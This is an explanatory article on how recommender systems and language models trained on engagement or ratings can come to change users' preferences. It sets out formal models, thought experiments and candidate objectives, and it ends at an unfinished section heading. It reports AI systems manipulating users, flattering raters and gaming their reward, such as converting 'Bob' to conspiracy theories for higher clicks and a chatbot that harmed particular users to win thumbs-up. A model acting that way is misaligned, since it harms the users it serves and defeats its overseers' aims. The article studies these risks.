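# Estimating and penalizing preference shifts induced by AI systems

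## What an induced preference shift is and why training can produce one

An induced preference shift is a change that an AI system causes in what a person values. Most research on the subject concerns recommender systems, the programs that decide which videos, posts or products a website shows each visitor. People's tastes change anyway, and few people would want to prevent that. But what a recommender shows its users has some effect on what they come to like, and companies generally train recommenders to increase clicks or viewing time. A recommender trained this way can succeed by finding things its users already like or by shifting their tastes toward things that are easier to provide.

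Chatbots raise the same problem when developers train them on users' ratings. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes a safety-trained language model that behaved harmfully toward particular users after further training to win users' thumbs-up.

Most of the vocabulary comes from two papers. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) developed it for recommenders, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extended it to AI systems in general.

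### Preferences and their neighbours

The 2022 paper represents a person's preferences at time $t$ as a list of numbers, $u_t$, and each item $x$ as a list of the same length. The value the person gets from an item is $u_t^\top x$, the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. Suppose the lists have two entries, one for dry journalism and one for sensationalized news, a contrast from Carroll and colleagues' slides for their talk on the paper. Someone with preferences (2, 1) then gets a value of 2 from a purely dry report and 1 from a purely sensational one. Nobody can observe $u_t$ directly. It is part of a larger internal state, $z_t$, which also includes everything else that affects the person's later behaviour.

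Behaviour, moods and beliefs can all change while preferences stay the same. A woman who stops clicking on cooking videos may have lost interest in cooking, which would be a preference shift. Or she may have learned that the recipes don't work (a change in belief), she may be in low spirits this week (a change in mood), or the site may have stopped showing her cooking videos (a change only in behaviour). Carroll and colleagues cite separate studies showing that simple changes to what a feed displays can affect behaviour, moods, beliefs and preferences.

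This separation is much harder to make in data than in theory. Methods that infer what people value from their clicks or ratings also pick up cravings, biases, moods and false beliefs, because these affect behavior too. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues say that a change of belief should generally not count as a change in what someone values. They find it debatable whether satiety should count, since a person who turns down a second breakfast right after the first has not really changed their tastes. But they doubt that anyone can fully disentangle such factors, so their formal model uses a "cognitive state", meaning anything in the person that affects how they judge an outcome. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) are even more wary of treating preferences as fixed things that can be read off. They describe preferences as layered processes that evolve continually and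 that interactions, including those with AI, reshape from time to time.

Calling a preference shift "induced" requires a baseline to compare it with. The slides show the same group of users under a fixed recommender and under others that learn in different ways, so any difference in where the group's tastes end up comes from the recommender. The usual baseline is how preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing or had not existed. In the 2024 paper, a system influences a person if the probabilities of the various courses their cognitive state might take differ from those under an inaction policy, which always does nothing. This definition is deliberately broad. It doesn't depend on intention, and it covers accidental side effects, so a system rewarded only for acting at random would count if it happened to change people.

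### What engagement measures

At each step, a recommender shows the user a list of items, called a slate, and the user picks one. The system's policy is the rule that determines the next slate from the history of slates and choices. Engagement is the user activity that the operator can observe, such as clicks or watch time, and operators treat it as a sign of value.

Myopic training teaches a system to maximize engagement at the next step only. Long-horizon training teaches it to maximize total engagement over many steps, typically by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its policy toward those that earn more reward. Recommenders were traditionally myopic, but in 2022 Carroll and colleagues described long-horizon optimization as a growing trend.

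In the notation above, long-horizon training maximizes the sum of $u_t^\top x_t$ over all steps, where $x_t$ is the item the user picked. Each item is scored by the preferences the user has at that moment, however the user came by them. For the earlier reader with preferences (2, 1), ten dry reports score 20. If an early run of sensational stories changes her preferences to (0, 3), ten more such stories score 30, which is 50% more. She used to value dry reporting and now gets nothing from it, but the sum has no term for that loss. Carroll and colleagues therefore call standard engagement metrics "preference-change-agnostic". A system could completely overwrite a user's tastes and still perform well, as long as the user stayed engaged.

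A system has an incentive to push users' tastes in a particular direction, rather than just being indifferent to them, because some preferences produce more reward than others. There may be more content for those preferences, or they may be stronger, since a devotee clicks more than someone who is lukewarm about everything. A system that optimizes over a long horizon has to model, at least implicitly, how users respond to what it shows them, including how their tastes change.

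None of this establishes how large the effect is on real platforms. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues still considered it an open empirical question whether deployed recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies. The argument that follows is about incentives.

### A decision process in which the reward can change

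The standard model for such arguments is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and one reward function that scores every step. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. Since there is only one reward function, the model cannot represent a person whose preferences change.

Carroll and colleagues make room with the dynamic-reward decision process (DR-MDP), which they define as

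$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle .$$

As before, $S$ is the set of outside states and $A$ is the set of actions. $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in, and each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition rule $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the joint probability of the next outside state and the next cognitive state, so the system's action $a_t$ can change both. $R_\theta$ and $R_{\theta'}$ may now score the same event differently, so someone has to decide which score to use.

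Engagement training makes that decision without announcing it. A click at time $t$ comes from the person as they are at time $t$, so a recommender that maximizes total clicks is in effect maximizing

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps that count. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward.

The paper's main example is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. At each step, the system either exposes him to conspiracy theories or does nothing. Exposure puts him in an "influenced" state, and doing nothing returns him to his "natural" one. Natural Bob scores exposure at −100 and being left alone at +10. Influenced Bob scores exposure at +100 and being left alone at −100. Bob starts out natural, so if the system exposes him at every step, it gets −100 the first time and +100 each time after that.

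| Steps that count | Total if the system always exposes Bob | Total if it always does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Over $H$ steps, exposure yields a total reward of $100H - 200$ and inaction yields $10H$. Exposure yields more when $H$ is at least 3, and its lead grows by 90 with each further step. At those horizons, the policy that maximizes real-time reward always turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

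If natural Bob judged all three steps, he would score constant exposure at −300 and inaction at 30. Influenced Bob would score them at 300 and −300. No policy is best according to both versions of Bob, a condition that Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. They compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count and find fault with all of them.

The argument that influencing Bob is best, because he suffers one loss and is pleased ever after, assumes that a person's welfare is a sum over moments and that scores from different selves lie on one scale. Philosophers and economists contest both assumptions. Saying that natural Bob would have named a loss larger than 100 if he really dreaded conversion doesn't settle the matter, because influenced Bob could then raise his own figure in turn, and so on without end.

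In another example from the paper's appendix, the influence is harder to defend. Before being influenced, a person scores being left alone at 5 and the influencing action at 0. Afterwards the scores are 25 and 20, so the person prefers being left alone both before and after. Over three steps, a system maximizes real-time reward by influencing twice and then stopping, for a total of 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, against 15 for leaving the person alone throughout. Influence raises the total because the influenced person scores both options higher. A recommender trained on engagement has a similar incentive to turn users into devotees if devotees click more than other people do.

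Treating $\theta$ as part of the state and keeping a single reward function doesn't avoid these problems. The most natural way to do this gives back the real-time reward, with the same incentives. Any other way leaves open whose score to use, which was the original problem.

### Why a short horizon is no cure

In Bob's table, the influence brings no net gain over a horizon of one or two steps, which suggests an easy remedy of keeping the system short-sighted. This has some merit. If training counts only five steps, the system cannot learn a scheme that takes twenty, and a scheme it could carry out may not have time to make up for what it loses at first.

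A theorem in the 2024 paper gives general conditions under which a long horizon leads a system to change a person's reward function. It covers settings with finitely many states and no randomness, in which the person has two possible reward functions and one particular action permanently switches them from the first to the second. Suppose that behavior after the switch can yield a higher long-run average real-time reward per step than any policy that never makes the switch. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximizes real-time reward makes the switch. Any reward lost in reaching the switch is lost only once, while the advantage continues at every step afterwards. Bob's case falls just outside the theorem because doing nothing restores his old views, but the same reasoning applies, since he gives a reward of 100 per step after the shift and 10 without it.

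Planning over too short a horizon can also lead a recommender to influence users harmfully. Consider a recommender that can show a user either proper news or clickbait. Clickbait brings more immediate reward, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which reduces reward from then on. A system with a horizon of one step ignores this later loss in reward, so it shows clickbait to every user who still trusts it. If it plans two or more steps ahead, it shows news. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

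The two cases together show that no horizon is safe in general. Lengthening it to get rid of clickbait may give the system time to learn how to make users addicted, which takes more steps and is rewarded later. Shortening it again brings back the clickbait. A myopic system also doesn't help people who have already changed. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, the system's best next step is to show him more conspiracy content, for a reward of 100 rather than −100.

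It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. In 2016 YouTube's recommender made what look like one-step decisions, choosing each video by its predicted effect on watch time over the whole session. It learned to make these predictions from sessions that earlier versions of the recommender had produced, and each new version generated the data for the next. Carroll and colleagues show that this cycle of deployment and retraining works like reinforcement learning. If the predictions are accurate enough, the cycle converges on the policy that is best over the long run, along with that policy's incentives. On real platforms, users and content keep changing, and the platforms filter and reorder recommendations for variety. Nobody had studied how much this weakens the effect.

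### The order of the work

If changing the horizon doesn't solve the problem, designers have to address preference change directly, which first requires criteria for which changes are acceptable. These criteria can't be derived from the mathematics. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman named Diana who lies tired on the couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but is glad of it once she feels energized. The decision process is identical to Bob's, including the payoffs, yet many people who would protect Bob from the system would let it nudge Diana.

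The designer next needs a baseline, because any policy will have some effect on its users and only a comparison can isolate it. With these two, the designer can estimate how a new policy would change people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues insist on doing this before deployment, using records of how users responded to earlier policies. Nobody can observe what is being estimated, so the estimate needs testing against real people before anyone relies on it. It makes sense to build a penalty or constraint into training only after that testing. In the 2022 simulations, such a penalty steered the recommender away from manipulative behaviour while it still generated engagement, but the users were also simulated.

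## Deciding which preference changes are acceptable

Carroll and colleagues begin their 2024 paper with the case of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. The assistant would have some justification for obeying either instruction. But if its developers trained it to maximize her later satisfaction, it may instead have learned to soothe her worries until she eats badly without guilt. She would then be truly satisfied with something that would have horrified her at the start.

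A designer can approach such cases in two ways, neither of which seems to be enough alone. The first is to decide whose judgement counts (Alice's at the beginning, say, or at the end) and let the system do whatever scores best by that judgement. The second is to look at how the change came about and rule out certain methods, whatever Alice thinks of the result. Carroll and colleagues' eight objectives belong to the first approach, while the law on manipulation and much of the philosophy belong mainly to the second.

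### Eight answers to the question of whose judgement counts

Let $r_\theta(t)$ be the reward that the person, in cognitive state $\theta$, would give to step $t$. The person's state is $\theta_0$ at the start, $\theta_t$ at step $t$ and $\theta_H$ at the end, and $\xi^\theta$ is the full sequence of these states. The inaction policy is $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. Except under ParetoUD, the designer looks for the policy that maximizes the expected value of the quantity shown.

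| Objective | Formula | Motive | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t r_{\theta_t}(t)$ | The self who lives through a moment should judge it | The system gains by moving people into states that give higher scores |
| Final reward | $\sum_t r_{\theta_H}(t)$ | People usually judge better in hindsight | Earlier selves count for nothing, so any influence that wins final approval pays |
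| Initial reward | $\sum_t r_{\theta_0}(t)$ | A system that ignores later changes should have no reason to cause them | It can lock people into old preferences, or push them away from those same preferences |
| Natural-shifts reward | $\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, r_\theta(t)$ | People should be free to develop as they would have without the system | It gives up on helping people improve beyond that course, and harmful influence can remain |
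| Constrained real-time reward | $\sum_t r_{\theta_t}(t)$, subject to $P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$ | With influence forbidden, real-time reward should be harmless | Often only inaction, or something close to it, meets the constraint |
| Myopic reward | $r_{\theta_t}(t)$ at each step alone | A system that ignores the future cannot plan to change it | Some influence pays at once, and the system is less capable |
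| Privileged reward | $\sum_t r_{\theta^*}(t)$ | One state $\theta^*$ gives the correct judgement | Someone must choose $\theta^*$, and serving it can still move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | An efficient policy that no reachable self ranks below inaction | Influence is fine if every self agrees that it helps | Often only inaction qualifies |

Using initial reward can reinforce preferences a person would otherwise have come to question, though it looks like the safest of the simple rules because nothing the person later comes to want can raise the score. Suppose the developers of a therapy chatbot learn a reward model from a user, Charlie, while he still endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought, and then train the chatbot to score well under that model over long conversations. The chatbot will probably encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them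 by himself. Retraining the reward model from time to time may not help, because a person who is already locked in can ask for more of the same.

A cooking game in the paper's appendix shows how a robot can have a reason either to change a player's preferences or to lock them in. The player can put onions into pots or deliver finished dishes, and at first enjoys only the deliveries. Carroll and colleagues assume that doing a task makes the player enjoy it more, so that placing one onion moves the player's preference halfway towards that task. Each dish takes three onions, so a player who enjoys placing onions can get enjoyment more often than one who enjoys deliveries. A robot partner that maximizes real-time reward therefore has a reason to block the plates until the player gives up on deliveries and comes to enjoy placing onions. A robot that maximizes initial reward has a reason to keep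 the player from ever putting an onion in a pot, even when the onion would raise the team's score.

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. The letters UD stand for unambiguous desirability, which requires that

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta,$$

where $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can be expected to earn in the eyes of self $\theta$. A self is reachable if some policy could bring it about. Among the policies that pass, the designer picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self and at least as good for the rest. The efficiency requirement stops the system from settling for inaction when something better is available.

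The paper illustrates this with Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An assistant can persuade Taylor to choose either career or leave Taylor undecided. The future Taylor who cooks would prefer cooking and the one who teaches would prefer teaching, but both, like the present Taylor, rank staying undecided last. Persuading Taylor to choose either career therefore passes the test. The test never adds the scores of different selves together, so the scores don't need to be on the same scale.

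ParetoUD has a precedent in the debate about nudges, which are changes in how an institution presents choices in order to steer people. Paul and Sunstein argued that a nudge is legitimate if the nudged person is better off by their own later judgement. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected that an illegitimate nudge can cause the person to approve of it later, and asked for the person's agreement both before and after the nudge. Carroll and colleagues describe ParetoUD as a generalization of Pettigrew's proposal to a long series of nudges.

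Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes the test, so the rule would often recommend doing nothing. They're right about cases like Bob's, where a single exposure to conspiracy theories leaves natural Bob 110 points worse off than being left alone, so no policy that exposes him can pass. But Taylor's case shows that the rule doesn't always recommend inaction. The rule also, oddly, gives a veto to every reachable self, including selves that only manipulation could produce, so the views of a converted Bob who may never exist carry as much weight as those of the real one.

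### What the rules do to Bob, Derek and Diana

Carroll and colleagues adapt another case from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In their version, a character named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would be averse to that life and score it at −10 per step.

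The table gives the best policy under each rule over three or more steps, when Bob starts out natural, Derek ambitious and Diana tired.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Expose him | Leave him alone | Nudge her |
| Final reward | Expose him | Push him into poetry, then stop at the last step | Nudge her |
| Initial reward | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Leave her alone |
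| Natural-shifts reward | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Leave her alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone |
| Myopic reward | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Leave her alone |
| Privileged reward | Depends on the chosen self | Depends on the chosen self | Depends on the chosen self |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone |

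Real-time reward and initial reward each fail in the case the other gets right. A system that maximizes real-time reward converts Bob, because he would be pleased afterward, and leaves Derek alone, because he would be miserable. A system that maximizes initial reward protects Bob, who dreads conversion, but pushes Derek into poetry and keeps him there at a reward of −10 per step. One can construct cases in which maximizing initial reward makes the later self arbitrarily unhappy. Natural-shifts reward gives the same results as initial reward here because, without the assistant, Bob would keep his views and Derek would go on dreaming, so their natural selves are their initial selves.

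Final reward produces a stranger policy for Derek, in which the system pushes him to write until the last step and then stops. Presumably the pause makes him ambitious again, so he approves of the life he had to lead when his preferences were different.

Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid the outcomes that Carroll and colleagues consider bad for Bob and Derek, but they do so by prescribing inaction, which also leaves Diana on the couch.

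Carroll and colleagues object to pushing Derek because they think it undesirable to make someone constantly unhappy for the sake of a goal they no longer hold, though they present their verdicts as judgements that a reader may reject. One could reply that Derek wanted to be a poet whether or not it made him happy, so he had accepted the unhappiness. But he may not have accepted that he would stop wanting to be a poet. The disagreement is about whether an ambition should still count after the person has lost it, and no reward value in the model helps answer that question.

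### Ratings as a form of final reward

Final reward plausibly describes how developers train language models, though it might seem the least attractive of the eight. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare finished responses, the developer fits a reward model that predicts their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score well. Suppose that each word or word fragment the model produces counts as one step. The rater judges the response only after reading all of it, in whatever state the reading has left them, which is $\theta_H$ in the notation above.

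A response can therefore earn a better rating by influencing the person who rates it. It may flatter them, sound more authoritative than it should, or hide information that would have lowered the score. Carroll and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell people what they want to hear, can be understood this way. The incentive doesn't depend on a long conversation. In Bob's case, even with a horizon of one step, converting him scores 100 under final reward, while leaving him alone scores 10.

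The reading needs some generous assumptions. Each rater has to begin every comparison in the same state, unaffected by the previous one. The reading treats the rater as the person being influenced, though someone else may later use the model. Carroll and colleagues also admit to stretching the idea of preference change, since reading a response may change little more than someone's preference for that response over another.

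If a whole turn of conversation counts as one step, ordinary RLHF can also be seen as similar to myopic reward, because the developer trains each reply for its own rating and ignores later turns. If users rated every turn and the developer trained on the sum, the objective would be close to real-time reward. A single rating at the end of a conversation, applied to everything in it, is final reward again, but in this version the system has an incentive to influence the user. The developer's choices about when to ask for ratings and what period to sum them over therefore determine which self the system serves.

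Hindsight can be useful, as in the clickbait example, where final reward correctly favors proper news because the disillusioned reader rates the clickbait lower in retrospect. Initial reward and natural-shifts reward both favor clickbait because they rely on the judgement of a reader who isn't yet disillusioned.

### Why the mathematics cannot settle the matter

Bob's and Diana's decision processes are identical, so a rule that takes in only states, actions, rewards and transitions has to treat the two alike. Carroll and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the right course is to side with natural Bob and with energized Diana. They then consider a system that may meet either person at random. Any single objective goes wrong with one of them, because it leads the system either to influence both, which converts Bob, or to influence neither, which leaves Diana on the couch.

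One possible reply is that the model is incomplete, because if exercise is good for people and conspiracy theories are bad for them, the state or the rewards ought to contain that information. Carroll and colleagues don't deny this. They also prove that any utility function over whole histories can be rewritten as an ordinary problem with one reward function, provided that the state records the history. This seems to help, since a correct objective, if there is one, could then be written down.

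The right objective is hard to find. Designers get reward values by asking people or watching them, but natural Bob may well report the same dislike as tired Diana, and converted Bob the same enthusiasm as energized Diana. A score of 100 also may not mean the same thing for both of them. A designer can write a special objective that handles two toy cases, but a social media company would need one that handles every hobby, travel interest and political party its feed might draw someone towards. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could design that by hand.

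A popular solution is to privilege the person's informed self, so that the system serves what people would want if they knew more or had thought harder. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept this as a partial solution. It works when a preference changes because someone has learned something, since the later preference is then in a sense better founded. But people's preferences also change when they drift, deliberately take up a new way of life, or adapt to surroundings that may be oppressive or addictive. In those cases the later preference is no better informed than the earlier one, so the rule doesn't determine which one the system should serve.

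People also disagree about what an ideal self would be like. It is usually defined as fully informed, calm and having plenty of time to reflect. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that these requirements are themselves preferences about preferences. Some people feel that what they truly want emerges in the more emotional parts of their lives, and a designer who defines the ideal self as calm overrules them before the system does anything.

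### Looking at how the change came about

If two cases with identical payoffs can still call for different treatment, the difference may lie in how the preferences changed. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann (2023) argues that people's values can change legitimately or illegitimately, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. The second duty is easy to neglect. A system that kept Charlie exactly as he was would cause no illegitimate changes, but it would prevent legitimate ones.

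It is harder to say what makes a preference change legitimate. One candidate is self-determination, or how far the person directed the change. This criterion fits many ordinary judgements but has trouble with some cases. For example, someone who expects to change may sign an agreement that restricts their future self. Signing is entirely self-determined, but it binds a later self who disagrees with the agreement. Alice's instruction about unhealthy food has the same form.

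Franklin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of wishes. A meta-preference is about which preferences one has. People who notice racist or sexist instincts in themselves, for example, may wish to be rid of them. A preference-change preference is about how one's preferences form. The two can conflict: a man who wants to enjoy exercise may still object to a hidden technique that makes him enjoy it. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference, because otherwise a passing wish to be a better person would justify almost anything.

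Several tests for whether a preference change is acceptable depend on how the change was brought about. According to the philosopher Ben Colburn, subliminal influence interferes with autonomy because it leaves people with preferences whose origin they cannot correctly understand. By this test, manipulation and induced addiction are unacceptable, while learning and deliberate work on one's own character are fine. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls influence manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. A less demanding view, libertarian paternalism, permits steering people towards goals they already have, as long as it involves no coercion or material incentives.

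Deception is perhaps the easiest of these wrongs to fit into the formal model. Carroll and colleagues mention an objective that scores every step as the person would score it with correct beliefs, so a system gains nothing by making the person's beliefs less accurate. This objective does not address influence that involves no falsehood, such as repetition or slowly forming a habit.

Consent helps settle some of the remaining cases. If Diana, on an energetic morning, asks her trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired, an evening nudge carries out her own plan. Without that request, the trainer is overruling her, and the charge of paternalism has some force. Consent counts for less when the person lacks the capacity to give it. Kanwal and Tran point to accounts of informed consent in bioethics, which distinguish autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or illness. But even sound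 consent does not guarantee a good outcome. An assistant could be honest with Derek, appeal to his reason and act only at his request, and he would still end up an unhappy poet. Tests of method can show that the assistant did not manipulate him, but not that he benefited.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI with the ideal of a good assistant instead of with preferences. Such an assistant doesn't presume to know what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision and stays neutral about which option is best. It lets the person's values grow through exploration, reflection, choice or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. With Derek, it might explain what a poet's life is like and leave the decision to him. This seems closer than any of the eight objectives to how a sensible friend would behave. But the ideal's definition includes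 "normatively acceptable" change, and society would still have to agree on what that covers.

### Endorsement, coherence and accurate beliefs

Kanwal and Tran try to turn such concerns into formulas. They would have a system maximize its estimate of a person's well-being, but only through policies that meet conditions they call meta-preferences. Three of these conditions concern the quality of a preference change, and another limits its size and speed. They write $\tau$ for the whole course of an interaction, $T$ for its last step, and $\varepsilon$ for the amount of trouble the designer will tolerate.

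Reflective endorsement requires that

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}},$$

where $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how dissatisfied the person is with what happened, judged from their preferences at the end. Dissatisfaction is high if the person can see a readily available alternative that they would have preferred. The condition protects Derek if the interaction ends while he is a poet. It does nothing for Bob, because a converted Bob endorses his conversion, and so it has the same weakness as final reward. Kanwal and Tran note that the result depends on the chosen end point, and mention averaging over a window or discounting later regret as alternatives. Neither would save Bob if the conversion lasted. Pettigrew's demand for approval beforehand as well would do so.

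Inner coherence draws on their view that preferences come in layers, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. The condition is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \le \varepsilon_{\text{coh}}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation, including the person's beliefs, and $D_{\text{coh}}$ measures how far the layers disagree about what to do in it. The factor $\gamma$, which is at most 1, can give later conflicts less weight. One possible measure of disagreement is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. Suppose a man would scroll rather than sleep with probability 0.9 if he followed his cravings, and with probability 0.1 if he followed his values. The divergence is about 0.53 bits, on a scale from 0 for full agreement to a maximum of 1.

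Kanwal and Tran intend a system to help people bring their practical goals back into line with their deeper commitments. Their example is someone who works longer hours to support a family but undermines family life as a result. However, their formula doesn't distinguish between changing the goals and changing the commitments. If a man values sleep but stays up late, his divergence falls to zero whether he learns to go to bed or stops caring about sleep. A system could therefore pass this test easily by wearing down people's values until they matched their cravings.

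Epistemic integrity concerns the factual beliefs that shape preferences. For each such belief $b^{(j)}$, with error $\mathcal{E}$ measured against the evidence, it requires that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{E}(b^{(j)}_{t+1})\big] \le \mathcal{E}(b^{(j)}_t).$$

In words, the system must not, in expectation, make any of these beliefs less accurate from one step to the next. This condition rules out Bob's case, provided that the conspiracy theories are false and someone can establish that. It also allows welcome changes. In earlier research, Kanwal and Tran found that inaccurate folk theories can shape students' educational preferences, and that correcting the theories changes the preferences. They apply the condition only to factual error, not moral disagreement, and advise caution where the evidence is thin. The condition would still allow a reader to drift from dry reporting to sensational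 stories, as long as the reader acquired no false beliefs.

Together, the three conditions rule out more preference changes than any one of them does alone. Bob's conversion violates epistemic integrity, and Derek's career as a poet violates reflective endorsement, at least while it lasts. Addiction would violate inner coherence as long as the addict still wished to stop. The hardest case is a gradual change of taste that involves no falsehood and leaves the person content. This also seems to be the kind of change a recommender is most likely to cause.

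### The European ban on manipulative techniques

The European Union's AI Act also considers the method, but it adds a requirement of harm. Franklin and colleagues quote Article 5 of the 2021 draft, which would have prohibited AI systems that use subliminal techniques to materially distort a person's behavior in a way that causes physical or psychological harm to that person or someone else. The Act as adopted in 2024 also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and it applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The harm must be significant, but it need only be reasonably likely. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines exclude lawful persuasion from the ban, along with manipulation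 that is unlikely to cause significant harm.

The legal test resembles Sunstein's because both depend on whether the influence left people able to decide for themselves. Because effects count as well as objectives, a company cannot defend itself merely by showing that nobody meant its recommender to manipulate. In other respects the ban is narrower than the philosophical criteria. It covers decisions and behavior, so a change in someone's values matters only if it affects what they decide or do. The requirement of significant harm probably excludes most gradual changes of taste. Compliance with Article 5 is therefore weak evidence that a system's effect on its users' preferences is acceptable.

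### Which criteria can be computed today

Carroll and colleagues expect standard reinforcement learning or existing variants of it to handle six of the eight objectives, provided the designer already knows every reachable reward function and how people move between them. The likely exceptions are final reward and ParetoUD. This doesn't much concern the researchers, because they regard final reward as the most prone to influence and ParetoUD as overly conservative.

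Outside toy examples, nobody has that knowledge. The objectives differ in how much of it they need. Real-time and myopic reward need the least, because they use the user's judgement at the time of each click or rating, so a company can approximate them from its ordinary logs. Initial reward needs a model of what the user wanted at the start. Natural-shifts and constrained real-time reward need an estimate of how the user would have changed without the system. ParetoUD needs the judgement of every self the user could become, including selves that never exist.

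Carroll and colleagues sketch a method in which the designer would gather a large and varied group of people, learn one reward function from everyone who shares a cognitive state, and estimate the transitions from records of how people moved between states. The method assumes that cognitive states are observable and that people in the same state want the same things and change in the same ways. The closest existing procedure, used in the 2022 recommender simulations, had to infer preferences from each user's history and assumed a formula linking preferences to choices.

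Kanwal and Tran leave most of their quantities unspecified, including the division of preferences into layers, the measures of conflict and regret, and the tolerances. Epistemic integrity is the closest to practical use, at least for beliefs that amount to forecasts. The Brier score, one of the measures they suggest, is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If someone gave an event a probability of 0.3 before a week of recommendations and 0.7 after it, and the event did not happen, their error rose from 0.09 to 0.49. A designer would still have to show that the recommendations caused the rise. Designers can survey people about endorsement, but the wording and order of questions affect the preferences people report.

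Representing consent and people's wishes about their own change would require extending the decision process. Its reward functions score events in the world and have no term for changing from one reward function to another, so Diana can't state in the model that she wants to become a person who likes exercise. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such terms but do not work them out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the more practical route of training assistants directly on human judgements of what good assistance looks like. Developers already have methods for this, such as RLHF. But if the people judging see only finished responses, the training creates the same incentive to influence them as any other training from ratings.

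## Choosing the baseline for comparison

The comparison is easy in Bob's case because the model includes a "do nothing" action and specifies what happens to Bob when the system takes it. Real recommenders have no such action, since a video app has to show some videos to anyone who opens it. Measuring how far a system has changed its users therefore requires first answering the question "relative to what?", which Carroll and colleagues raise in their 2024 paper.

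A badly chosen baseline can hide any amount of influence. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) studies how to train systems that gain nothing by steering people's preferences. Its method scores the system as if people's preferences had followed a baseline. If the designer uses the system's own effect on preferences as the baseline, the measured influence is always zero and the method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. The baseline must therefore not depend on the action under evaluation, even indirectly.

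Farquhar and colleagues describe three kinds of baseline. In the table, $z_t$ stands for the person's preferences now, $s_t$ for the rest of the situation, and $\bar z$ for the preferences the baseline assumes for $n$ steps later. The sign $\sim$ means "drawn at random from".

| Baseline | Assumed preferences | What the designer must have |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | $\bar z \sim p_{\bar\pi}(z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t)$ | A trusted policy $\bar\pi$, and a simulation good enough to show what it would do to people |
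| State baseline | $\bar z \sim \hat p(z_{t+n} \mid z_t, s_t)$ | A rule $\hat p$ for how preferences tend to develop |
| Fixed state | $\bar z = z_t$ | A record of present preferences, and reason to expect little change |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and the other two rougher substitutes. In their simulated recommender, all three slowed the drift in users' preferences by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slightly ahead. Because the results were so close, the choice of baseline depends mostly on what each one leaves out.

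### The preferences a person started with

The simplest baseline is a fixed state, usually a person's preferences when they began using the system. It requires only a record or an estimate of those preferences, and it attributes every later change to the system. That attribution is plausible over an evening's viewing but plainly wrong over years. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which adolescents are especially sensitive to novelty and social approval, while older people care more about emotional stability and close relationships. A video site can hardly be responsible for all of that difference in someone who joined at fifteen and is now thirty.

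In 2022 Carroll and colleagues offered initial preferences as a very crude first proposal, aware that training on them alone would lock people in.

### An assumed rule of natural drift

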